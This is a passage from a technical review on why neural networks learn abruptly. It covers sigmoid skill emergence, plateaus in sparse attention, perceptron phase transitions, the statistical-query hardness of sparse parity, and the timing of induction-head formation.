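The network took longer than the model to finish learning each skill because computing a parity requires several neurons, and each follows a sigmoid at its own speed. In a small example with three neurons, the slowest took about twice as long as the other two, which gave the total a long tail. A transformer trained on five skills with $\alpha=0.9$ also followed the predicted spacing, with the time for a skill to reach 5% of its final strength growing as its rank to the power 1.9.

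Similar one-constant adjustments worked for data and model size. The network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it, and about four hidden neurons to represent it. With only ten hidden neurons, most runs learned the two most common skills and part of the third. The exceptions among the ten runs were one that learned the fourth skill instead of the third and one that learned the third but missed the second.

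These thresholds in data and model size follow from how many examples or neurons each skill needs, so a one-layer model with the same adjustments also reproduces them. The feedback between layers explains only the abruptness over training time.

Nam and colleagues speculate that a model with separate, built-in skills can describe a network in which all skills share the same neurons because the network learns in stages, finishing one skill before it starts the next, so the skills hardly interfere. By their equations, this requires very small starting weights. For the first skill to reach 95% before the second reaches 5%, the starting strength must be below about $S/350$. For the fourth and fifth skills, it must be below about $S/(1.7\cdot10^{7})$, because their frequencies are closer together. The stages therefore overlap more as skills become rarer, so with many skills, something else would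 have to explain the lack of interference.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should study such models before they turn to nonlinear activations. Arora and Goyal had remarked that an explanation from gradient-based training seemed difficult, and Nam, Lee and colleagues cite the parity results in reply. Those results show that an emergence curve can be derived from the training equations. But the skills in that model are defined in advance, and Arora and Goyal were concerned with skills in ordinary text, which nobody has written down as functions.

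*Position* also explains why the starting weights matter so much. The equations for $a_k$ and $b_k$ keep $a_k^2-b_k^2$ constant. If one weight starts at 1 and the other at 0, the smaller one has a full-size gradient immediately, and the plateau disappears. If the two start equal in size but with opposite signs, both shrink to zero and the skill never emerges. The sigmoid law requires both weights to start small, similar in size and with the same sign.

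### Why attention has to wait for the weights

The same feedback can arise between an attention layer and the weights that process its output. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which one token out of many determines the answer. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ numbers each. The correct output is $y^*=W^*x_T$, where $x_T$ is the last vector and $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The network has to learn both to attend to $x_T$ and to multiply it by $W^*$.

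Their simplified attention layer computes

$$y=W\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t x_t,\qquad A_t=\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}} .$$

The parameters are the attention scores $a_t$ and the matrix $W$. Unlike in a real transformer, the scores depend only on position, not on the tokens' content. All scores start equal, and $W$ starts at zero.

From this start, two numbers describe the whole course of training. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$. The other is $\Delta a$, the difference between the score of the last token and that of any other token. With $A$ for the share of attention on the last token, the equations are

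$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{A(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}-\frac{(1-A)^2w}{d(T-1)},$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt}=A(1-A)\left(\frac{w(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}+\frac{(1-A)w^2}{d(T-1)}\right).$$

In both equations, the first fraction comes from the relevant token and the second from the irrelevant ones.

At the start, $w=0$ and $A=1/T$. The weights then grow at the rate $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, since even uniform attention lets in a small part of the relevant token. The attention scores don't change yet, because every term in their equation contains $w$. While $W$ is zero, the output is zero wherever the attention points, so moving the attention cannot reduce the error. As the weights improve, the gradient on the attention scores gets stronger, and the resulting improvement in attention gives the weights a clearer signal.

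Zucchet and colleagues estimated the length of the plateau by replacing the equations with linear ones that hold near the start. Writing $\lambda=1/(\sqrt d\,T)$,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\lambda(1+\Delta a),\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\lambda w,$$

with the solution $w=\sinh\lambda t$ and $\Delta a=\cosh\lambda t-1$. At $\lambda t=0.1$, for example, $w$ has reached 0.1 and $\Delta a$ only 0.005. The loss falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time of about

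$$t_{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right).$$

When they solved the full equations numerically, with the relevant token appearing $B$ times in each sequence, the length of the plateau followed

$$1.51\;T^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}.$$

The fitted exponents of $T$ and $d$ are almost exactly those of $\sqrt d\,T$, but the fit shows no sign of the logarithm. At $T=4{,}096$ and $d=64$, the logarithm would have raised the exponents to about 1.09 and 0.55. For the same values, the formula predicts that an 80% drop in loss takes 178,000 units of time, while the fit gives about 44,000.

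The discrepancy comes from the linear approximation. Attention on the relevant token grows as $e^{\Delta a}/T$, which soon outpaces a straight line. Keeping this exponential, for long sequences and large $d$, gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\lambda e^{\Delta a},\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\lambda w\,e^{\Delta a}.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first yields $\Delta a=w^2/2$, so growth runs away after

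$$\frac1\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sqrt d\,T\approx1.25\,\sqrt d\,T .$$

The fitted law gives $1.33\sqrt d\,T$ in the same example. The plateau is therefore proportional to sequence length and to the square root of the dimension, with no logarithmic factor.

### How repetition shortens the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues examined two kinds of repetition common in ordinary text. A name may occur several times within one passage, and facts about a well-known person may occur in many passages.

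If the relevant token appears $B$ times in a sequence of length $T$, uniform attention at the start of training gives it $B/T$ of the total attention instead of $1/T$. Both the weights and the attention scores then receive stronger gradients. The plateau becomes shorter by a factor of $B$, so two appearances have the same effect as halving the sequence length.

Repetition across sequences works through the weights. With probability $q$, the researchers replaced the relevant token with one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The network quickly learned the correct output for that vector. This was enough to draw attention to the right position, which then sped up learning for all other vectors. Near the start, the growth rate is

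$$\frac1T\sqrt{q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{d}} .$$

The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to the inverse of this rate. For $d=256$, the inverse is $16T$ without repetition, $8.7T$ when the special vector appears in a tenth of the sequences, and $2T$ when it appears in half. Repetition also shortened the plateau in the loss measured on sequences without the special vector.

The advantage is temporary, because a network trained with cross-sequence repetition sees fewer examples of the other vectors and so learns more slowly in the long run. Real transformers can also overfit to the repeated data. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that low diversity makes attention patterns form faster, but that high diversity is better if training continues long enough. Their theory covers only how fast the network learns the training data and does not predict when overfitting begins.

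This may explain Chan and colleagues' finding that sequences with repeated characters favored learning from the prompt. If repetition helps the necessary attention pattern form earlier, the network can start using the prompt sooner.

Repetition in the output can have an even stronger effect. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), transformers that had to repeat the first input token at every output position showed no noticeable plateau in the loss, although accuracy still stalled briefly. On other tasks, the transformers tended to repeat a single token early in training, even when this was wrong. Evidently, training doesn't always plateau when an answer depends on one token.

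### What changes in a full transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. The relevant token changed position from sequence to sequence, and an extra input feature marked it. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped. Longer sequences and higher dimensions lengthened the plateau, and repetition within the sequence shortened it, but the exponents differed. The table also compares Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a smaller transformer.

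| Network and training method | Exponent of $d$ | Exponent of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, exact gradient | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |

The theory fits the dependence on sequence length well when the transformer trains with SGD, the optimizer the theory assumes. It does not fit the dependence on dimension with either optimizer. Quadrupling the dimension should double the length of the plateau, but at an exponent of 1.29 the plateau becomes six times as long. The choice of optimizer therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

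Adam was up to almost 100 times faster than SGD on the hardest versions of the task. When the relevant token was always in the same place, the exponent of $T$ fell from 0.58 to about 0.3, presumably because a transformer learns to use a position more easily than a marker. Adding layers or heads made comparatively little difference. More repetition across sequences still shortened the transformer's plateau, but no power law fitted the effect.

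The simplified model thus predicts which changes to the data lengthen or shorten a plateau, but it is much less reliable at predicting by how much.

The researchers also tested associative recall, in which a transformer reads a list of paired tokens and must complete one of the pairs. The plateau lengthened as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, much more steeply than in the regression task. The recall task requires two attention patterns, which emerged together. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each pattern's emergence is delayed by the other's and that the delays multiply, but they have not derived the exponent. Repetition within the sequence sped up the ability's emergence by a factor of up to four, and repetition across sequences by a factor of up to two. With too much repetition, the transformer could learn shortcuts, such as choosing the value that appears most often, which fail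 when nothing repeats.

### Networks that find their own features

The solutions above either build in the skills or reduce training to two numbers. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a stronger result for a two-layer nonlinear network that starts from random weights. The target is a sum of many hidden features,

$$f_*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x),$$

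where $x$ is a random vector of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution. Each feature responds to one direction $v_p$ and has a strength $a_p$. The network has to find these directions by SGD, with a new example at every step.

The central quantity is $u$, the squared overlap between a neuron's direction and a hidden one. It is 1 for a perfect match, and for a random start it is around $1/d$. If $\sigma$ is a particular fourth-degree polynomial, the overlap with a feature of strength $a$ at first follows

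$$\frac{du}{dt}\approx 8a\,u^2,\qquad u(t)\approx\frac{1}{1/u(0)-8at}.$$

The neuron learns the direction at around $t=1/(8a\,u(0))$. The squared term makes the transition sharper than in the sigmoid law. If $u$ starts at 0.001, it is only 0.01 after 90% of this time. A sigmoid with the same starting value reaches 33% of its final strength after 90% of its half-learning time.

The initial feedback here comes from the shape of $\sigma$, which keeps the gradient very weak until a neuron points in roughly the right direction. This feedback would exist even without a product of two layers. The loss stays almost flat until the neuron is aligned with that direction, because its contribution to the output grows only after that point, and then quickly.

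Ren and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each of the strongest features has such a transition, with almost no learning shortly before it and almost complete learning shortly after. They also derive the separation between features that Nam and colleagues had assumed. While the neurons are small, they barely affect one another. Once a neuron matches a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting other neurons.

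The order in which the network learns features depends on chance as well as on their strength. For the fourth-degree polynomial, the network next learns the feature with the largest product of strength and squared overlap with an unused neuron. A slightly weaker feature can therefore come first if a neuron happens to start closer to it. This is a proved case of the dependence on random seeds that other researchers have observed in experiments.

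If the strengths follow $a_p=p^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the individual transitions add up to a smooth power law. For $\beta=0.8$, the loss falls as $t^{-0.75}$ until the network's width limits it. In a simulation with 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions, the best loss for a given amount of computation fell slightly faster than predicted. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite number of features.

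The proof requires perpendicular feature directions, normally distributed inputs, a very small learning rate and far fewer features than input dimensions. It also assumes that each neuron's output weight is tied to the size of its input weights. Real text satisfies none of the conditions on the data. The result still shows that abrupt learning and a smooth scaling law can both follow from SGD without built-in skills.

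Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, find a threshold in the amount of data rather than in training time. They study two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons, and let the number of examples grow in proportion to the input dimension. For a class of these networks, they derive the ratio of examples to dimensions at which gradient descent begins to learn the hidden features.

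### Plateaus in deeper networks

With more layers, more factors have to grow together. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated the length of the first plateau for networks with smooth activations. A simple equation conveys the idea. Suppose that $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ while the others start at ordinary size. The gradient for each small layer contains the other $r-1$ small layers as factors, so their common size $s$ grows roughly as

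$$\frac{ds}{dt}\approx\Gamma\,s^{\,r-1}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the correct output correlates with the individual inputs. With one small layer, growth starts at full speed. With two, the delay is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the sigmoid law. With $r \geq 3$ small layers, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the delay is about $5/\Gamma$ for two small layers, $100/\Gamma$ for three and $5{,}000/\Gamma$ for four. The total number of layers changes only the constants, so a deep network with a single small layer has no delay from small weights.

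A network can begin learning several features at once as it leaves the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese find that in networks with a single output, all features of the target initially contribute to one common direction of growth, in proportions set by the target and the data. A single drop in the loss therefore need not correspond to a single skill, although it does in Nam and colleagues' model.

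Their theory covers only the first escape. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved a full sequence of plateaus and drops for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with specific training data, but not for deeper networks in general.

The theory also requires $\Gamma$ to be greater than zero, which means that at least one input alone must carry some information about the answer. Sparse parity with two or more relevant bits doesn't meet this condition, so a network that starts near zero has no first-order signal to amplify.

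## Problems that have enough data but are slow to learn

The oldest statistical account of sudden learning dates from around 1990, when physicists applied statistical mechanics, the theory of systems with many particles, to neural networks. They counted the weight settings that agree with the examples and calculated how well a typical one would do on new inputs. Their calculation explains some jumps well, but it only gives the point at which the data determines the answer, and a network may need much longer to find that answer.

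### Counting the weight settings that fit

The standard example is the perceptron, a network that multiplies each of $N$ inputs by a weight and outputs only the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights labels random inputs, and a "student" has to match the labels. In one version, every weight is $+1$ or $-1$. Géza Györgyi found in 1990 that the student in this version can jump from poor to perfect generalization as the number of examples grows. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) reported the same kind of jump a few months later in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*.

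Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, derive a jump by simple counting:

1. A student with a fraction $p$ of its weights wrong mislabels a new input with probability $\varepsilon = \arccos(1-2p)/\pi$, because the error is proportional to the angle between the two weight vectors.
2. This student agrees with the teacher on $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
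3. There are $\binom{N}{pN}$ such students. With $\alpha = m/N$ examples per weight, the expected number that fit all the examples is about

$$e^{N\left[s(p)\,+\,\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]},\qquad s(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy $s(p)$ measures how many students there are at a given distance from the teacher, and the second term measures how fast the examples eliminate them. Bad students are far more numerous than good ones, but each example also eliminates a larger share of them. For 1,000 weights, the expected numbers are:

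| Weights wrong | Error on new inputs | Students | Left after 1,000 examples | Left after 1,300 | Left after 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | $10^{23}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| 5% | 14% | $10^{85}$ | $10^{18}$ | 0.003 | $10^{-16}$ |
| 15% | 25% | $10^{182}$ | $10^{55}$ | $10^{17}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| 25% | 33% | $10^{243}$ | $10^{67}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{-21}$ |
| 50% | 50% | $10^{299}$ | 0.03 | $10^{-92}$ | $10^{-152}$ |

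After 1,300 examples, the typical remaining student still mislabels more than a quarter of new inputs, but after 1,500, almost certainly only the teacher's weights are left. In this calculation, the error drops from about 25% straight to zero at 1.448 examples per weight, when the last wrong students are eliminated. The error cannot fall gradually, because students that are nearly right are so rare that the examples have already eliminated them.

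The true threshold is lower, because a few unusual datasets that leave an enormous number of students can make the expected number large even when typical datasets leave none. Physicists had calculated the typical case with a method that lacked a proof. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) supplied the proof in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, putting the threshold at about 1.249 examples per weight. The threshold could not be below 1, since each label provides at most one bit of information and there are $N$ unknown bits.

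Standard bounds in learning theory don't predict the jump. They treat all students above a given error as equally hard to eliminate, and for this problem they guarantee perfect learning only after on the order of $N^{3/2}$ examples, or about 32,000 for 1,000 weights. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, point out that the error can fall abruptly even though such bounds fall smoothly with more data.

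### Why continuous weights learn gradually

If the weights can take any value, there are always students arbitrarily close to the teacher. The share of students at an angle $\pi\varepsilon$ from the teacher is roughly proportional to $\sin(\pi\varepsilon)^{N}$, so the same counting argument gives

$$e^{N\left[\ln\sin(\pi\varepsilon)\,+\,\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]}.$$

For large $\alpha$ this expression peaks near $\varepsilon = 1/\alpha$. The typical student's error is about 9% with 10 examples per weight and 5% with 20. More exact calculations change the constant, but the error remains inversely proportional to $\alpha$. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) extended the result to smooth networks in general, whose error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Networks that are not smooth, such as those with discrete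 weights, can jump to perfect generalization.

However, discrete possibilities do not guarantee a jump. Haussler and colleagues consider rules of the form "true if all the inputs in a list are on", with random inputs. Suppose the correct rule has an empty list, so the answer is always "true". Each example then eliminates every input that is off, which is about half of those remaining. With 1,000 inputs, about 31 remain after five examples, and a rule that requires all 31 to be on is almost always wrong. By 15 examples, probably none remain and learning is perfect. If the correct answer is always "false", the upper bound on the error falls gradually, although the inputs and the set of possible rules are the same. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many wrong rules there are at each level of error.

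None of this uses a training rule. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes the advantage of the method as not having to solve the complicated equations for how the weights change. Instead, one sums over all weight settings and assumes that noisy training has run long enough to reach equilibrium. In equilibrium, the probability of a setting depends only on its number of training errors $E$:

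$$P(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta E(w)}}{\sum_{w'}e^{-\beta E(w')}} .$$

A larger $\beta$ means less noise. For very noisy training of the $\pm1$ perceptron, only the product $\beta\alpha$ matters. The teacher's weights become the most probable outcome at $\beta\alpha\approx1.69$, but a poorly generalizing state remains a local optimum until 2.08. Between these values, a student that starts in the poor state can stay there for a long time, so the theory's assumption that training reaches equilibrium may fail.

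### When the best known algorithm needs more data

Even when only one student fits the data, an algorithm still has to find it. With 1,000 weights of $\pm1$, there are $2^{1000}$ possible students, far too many to check one by one. Barbier and colleagues compared the amount of data that determines the answer with the amount an efficient algorithm needs to find it. Their algorithm, generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight and repeatedly revises both using all the examples. For very large problems, a short set of equations gives GAMP's error exactly.

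On the $\pm1$ perceptron, GAMP generalizes perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determines the weights but GAMP fails to find them. This range is a statistical–computational gap. Barbier and colleagues said they knew of no efficient algorithm that did better, and tended to believe that none exists. They had no proof, so a better algorithm could narrow the gap.

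Some perceptrons have no such gap. When the weights were a mixture of zeros and normally distributed numbers, the best achievable error fell smoothly and GAMP matched it at every amount of data. In another rule, the output depended only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeded a cutoff. With $\pm1$ weights and the cutoff set so that both outputs were equally common, one example per weight was enough to determine the rule, but GAMP did no better than guessing until 1.36 examples per weight and needed 1.566 to learn it perfectly. A neural network with two hidden layers needed considerably more data and many more training steps than GAMP to learn this rule even approximately.

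Some gaps are far wider. Suppose a signal consists of 10,000 numbers, of which only 100, in unknown positions, are not zero. Each measurement is a random weighted sum of all 10,000. If the measurements give the size of each sum but not its sign, slightly more than 100 of them still determine the signal, apart from its overall sign. That is almost as few as when the signs are known, but recovering the signal takes far more computation, and GAMP does no better than guessing with fewer than 5,000 measurements.

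### How little data sparse parity requires

In sparse parity, the label is the parity of a small hidden subset of the input bits. It is the standard example of a wide gap between the data needed to identify the subset and the time needed to learn it. With 50 bits and a hidden subset of 3, 19,600 subsets are possible. A wrong subset gives the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets that remain. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong subset remains is less than 1 in 50,000.

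The amount of data needed grows very slowly with the number of bits. With 100 bits there are 161,700 candidates, about eight times as many, but three more examples make up for the increase. In general, the number of examples needed grows as $k\log n$ for a subset of $k$ bits out of $n$, while the number of candidates grows roughly as $n^k$.

The search in sparse parity is hard because a candidate with two of the three correct bits is no more accurate than one with none. A learner that scores candidates by their accuracy therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer. In the perceptron, by contrast, a student with 5% of its weights wrong is still right on 86% of new inputs.

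In the statistical-query model, a learner uses averages over the data instead of single examples. Each query specifies a quantity and returns its average with an error of up to $\tau$. Because different parities are uncorrelated, a quantity between $-1$ and $1$ can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. One query can therefore test at most $1/\tau^2$ parities.

With $\tau=0.1$, a query can test up to 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner needs about 196 queries. With $\tau=0.01$, a query could test 10,000, so about two would do. But estimating an average to within 0.01 takes around 10,000 examples, compared with 100 for an error of 0.1. Either way the work comes to about 20,000 evaluations, roughly the same as trying every subset. For $T$ queries, the general bound is

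$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\;\geq\; c\,n^k$$

for some constant $c$ when $k$ is fixed.

The bound matters for neural networks because a gradient is also an average over examples, with an error that depends on the batch size. The bound does not apply to every algorithm. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset. Gaussian elimination can solve these equations from about $n$ examples in about $n^3$ steps, however large $k$ is, but it fails if even a few labels are wrong.

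### Neural networks near the limit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to the statistical-query bound. The experiments trained 15 kinds of network on fresh random examples at every step. These included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-wave activations, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, the hidden subsets had 2 to 4 bits, and the batches had 1 to 1,024 examples.

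In every combination, at least 20% of runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates. Transformers also learned the task, but only with batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimizer. For small inputs, the learning time grew as a power of $n$, and the exponent increased with $k$, as expected from the bound's $n^{O(k)}$ form. For larger inputs the exponent was larger, so the networks did not stay close to the limit.

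In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose rapidly. But for some networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and polynomial activations, error fell steadily from the start when the batches were large.

The obvious guess is that training wanders at random until it happens on the right subset. Barak and colleagues reject this for several reasons:

- **Dependence on the subset size.** A random starting point is close to a solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$. A random search over weights would therefore take exponentially long even for small $k$, but the measured times depended strongly on $k$.
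- **No lucky runs.** A search that tried one of 19,600 candidates at random per step would succeed within the first 1,000 steps about 5% of the time. In a million training runs, none finished much sooner than the typical run.
- **Starting weights.** Runs with the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. If training were a random walk driven by the examples, the times would vary much more.
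- **Width.** A thousand independent searchers would finish about a thousand times sooner than one. The researchers tried widths of up to 3 million neurons and saw no such speedup.

Extra width did reduce the number of unusually slow runs. Edelman and colleagues later found that wider networks can make up for limited data. The two results are compatible because these experiments had an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

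The networks could still find the hidden bits when the researchers flipped 49% of the training labels at random, though it took much longer. Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, so the networks weren't carrying out some form of it either.

### The signal in the gradient

The networks had a faint signal to follow from the first step. To see where it comes from, write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity $y$ of the hidden subset is the product of its bits. Take a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose output is the sum of the bits if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss rewards agreement between the output and $y$, the gradient for weight $i$ is

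$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,x_i\;\mathbb{1}\big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge 0\big]\Big].$$

Since $x_i^2=1$, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if the bit is in the hidden subset and adds it otherwise. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the majority vote of all the bits correlates with a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is relevant, or $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

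The known formula for the majority vote gives the gap for 51 bits. The fourth column gives the number of examples at which the gap equals the random noise in the average. The last column gives the number of examples after which the chance that a wrong candidate remains is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Hidden bits | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, irrelevant bit | Examples for gap to match noise | Examples that determine the answer |
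|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 170 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 430,000 | 28 |

Adding two more hidden bits increases the data needed to determine the answer by a third, but it increases the data needed to detect the gradient signal about 2,600-fold. In general, the gap shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so a learner needs on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples to detect it.

The ReLU activation is important here because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 however small the weights are, and this sharp threshold correlates with parities of many bits. The smooth activations covered by the theory of saddle escape give a network with weights near zero no first-order signal for parity. When $k$ is odd, the neuron also needs a bias (a constant added to the sum), because an unbiased majority vote has no correlation with parities of an even number of bits.

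The same signal explains how a network can make progress during a plateau. At each step, a relevant weight moves slightly in a consistent direction, while noise pushes all the weights back and forth. After $t$ steps, the consistent movement has grown in proportion to $t$, but the noise has grown only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The loss stays almost flat until the relevant weights outgrow all the irrelevant ones.

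Barak and colleagues confirmed this by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew visibly during the plateau, and differently than it did in training on random labels. In single neurons with a sine-wave activation, the Fourier gap also grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

They prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn sparse parity by this route, though under stricter conditions than in the experiments. The initial weights must all be $\pm1$, $k$ must be even, and each batch must contain on the order of $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, the hidden bits stand out after a single step, so the proof replaces many steps with a large batch. Their proof for batches of any size covers only a special network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own group of bits. This network's plateau comes from the multiplied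 weights, and it takes up nearly all of the training time when the input is long and there are three or more hidden bits.

Training several layers together can also create a signal that no layer has by itself. A three-layer network with squared activations can represent a four-bit parity as a parity of two parities. If only the first layer is trained, its average gradient is exactly zero. When all the layers were trained together, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps.

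### Training repeatedly on a small sample

Training on fresh examples at every step uses far more data than the task requires. Barak and colleagues also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons repeatedly on a fixed sample. With a large sample, training and test accuracy rose together. With a very small one, the network never found the rule. At intermediate sizes, it showed grokking. Stronger weight decay allowed the network to learn from smaller samples, but too much prevented learning.

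The statistical mechanics of learning has a similar-looking result. Kinzel describes a parity machine, a network whose output is the product of the signs of several perceptrons. With two or more perceptrons, a student network can fit a number of examples proportional to its number of weights and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Above a critical amount of data, it suddenly begins to generalize. This does not explain grokking, because the threshold is in the amount of data rather than training time, and an equilibrium calculation has no variable for time.

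### Consequences for statistical accounts

Under gradient training, the gap between when a two-bit and a four-bit parity appear can be thousands of times larger than a theory would predict if it only counted the examples needed to determine a skill. Such a theory would predict that they appear at nearly the same time. The basic quantization model does not account for this difference. Minniti and colleagues' formula can account for it through the conditional complexity $\kappa$, but a skill's $\kappa$ cannot be inferred from the amount of data that determines the skill.

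Percolation has a related weakness, since the third phase of training came long after the data percolated. An ideal Bayesian learner would solve the 50-bit parity problem after about 30 examples, so its learning curve is of little use for predicting when a network will solve it.

These problems are a weaker objection to Arora and Goyal's theory because it starts from a measured scaling law. The losses in that law come from networks trained by gradient descent, so they already include the extra loss from anything training failed to find. The objection is also weaker against Wurgaft and colleagues, who fit their learning rate to trained transformers.

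This defense works well for predictions about average competence but poorly for predictions about particular abilities, as the example of a model that makes no progress in mathematics showed. A rare skill is even easier to miss. If one token in 1,000 depended on a hidden parity, guessing between two possible words would add only 0.0007 to the average loss. The defense also applies only to training methods like those used in the measurements.

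How often this matters in practice depends on how well hidden the patterns in real data are. Sparse parity with random inputs is close to the worst case, because a group of bits that leaves out even one relevant bit carries no information about the answer. Barak and colleagues discuss several results in which a little more structure makes learning fast. For example, networks can learn parities efficiently if the relevant bits always have the same value. For polynomials that depend on only a few directions in a $d$-dimensional input, gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples that grows as $d^2$ instead of $d^p$, where $p$ is the degree. This holds if the second-order part of the target depends on all the relevant directions, which rules out parities of three or more bits because they have no second-order part.

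Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks such as language processing and programming contain subtasks that resemble parity. Parity itself becomes easier to learn when the data includes intermediate answers, as in the experiment where learning two short parities helped a network learn their combination.

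## Induction heads explained from the data and from training

Induction heads are attention heads that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. Their formation is one of the best-studied abrupt changes in language models. Researchers have predicted when it happens from training data and settings, and have also derived it from the equations of gradient descent. The results seem to conflict on whether model size matters and whether longer contexts speed up or delay the change.

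### How an induction head works

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model should give "sat" a high probability. It can do so with attention heads in two layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information from each token to the token after it. The position of "sat" then also holds the information that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" attends to positions that follow an earlier "cat". This leads it to "sat", and it raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

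The first layer is necessary because the positions of "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information. The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first reported that these heads form abruptly. In models of every size with more than one layer, the heads appeared within a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the training loss. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and most of this difference appeared in the same period.

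When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

### A formula based on batch size and context size

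Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a way to predict the transition before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters for one pass over a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). Their analysis covered 35 models, including six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

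To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. During the second pass, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that an induction head should find. They fitted three straight lines to the best head's score over the course of training and took the first bend as the emergence time. The number of updates before that point approximately followed

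$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update contains $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N=UBC=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. When fitted to 80% of the models, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates for the remaining models.

For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $16^{0.37}$ is 2.79, and $1{,}024^{0.62}$ is 73.5. The formula therefore predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Three runs with different seeds averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens.

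Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula to their measurements and did not derive it from the statistics of text or from gradient descent. If a model had to see a fixed number of tokens, both exponents would be 1, and if it needed a fixed number of updates, both would be 0. The fitted values lie in between, so larger batches and longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed but increase the number of tokens.

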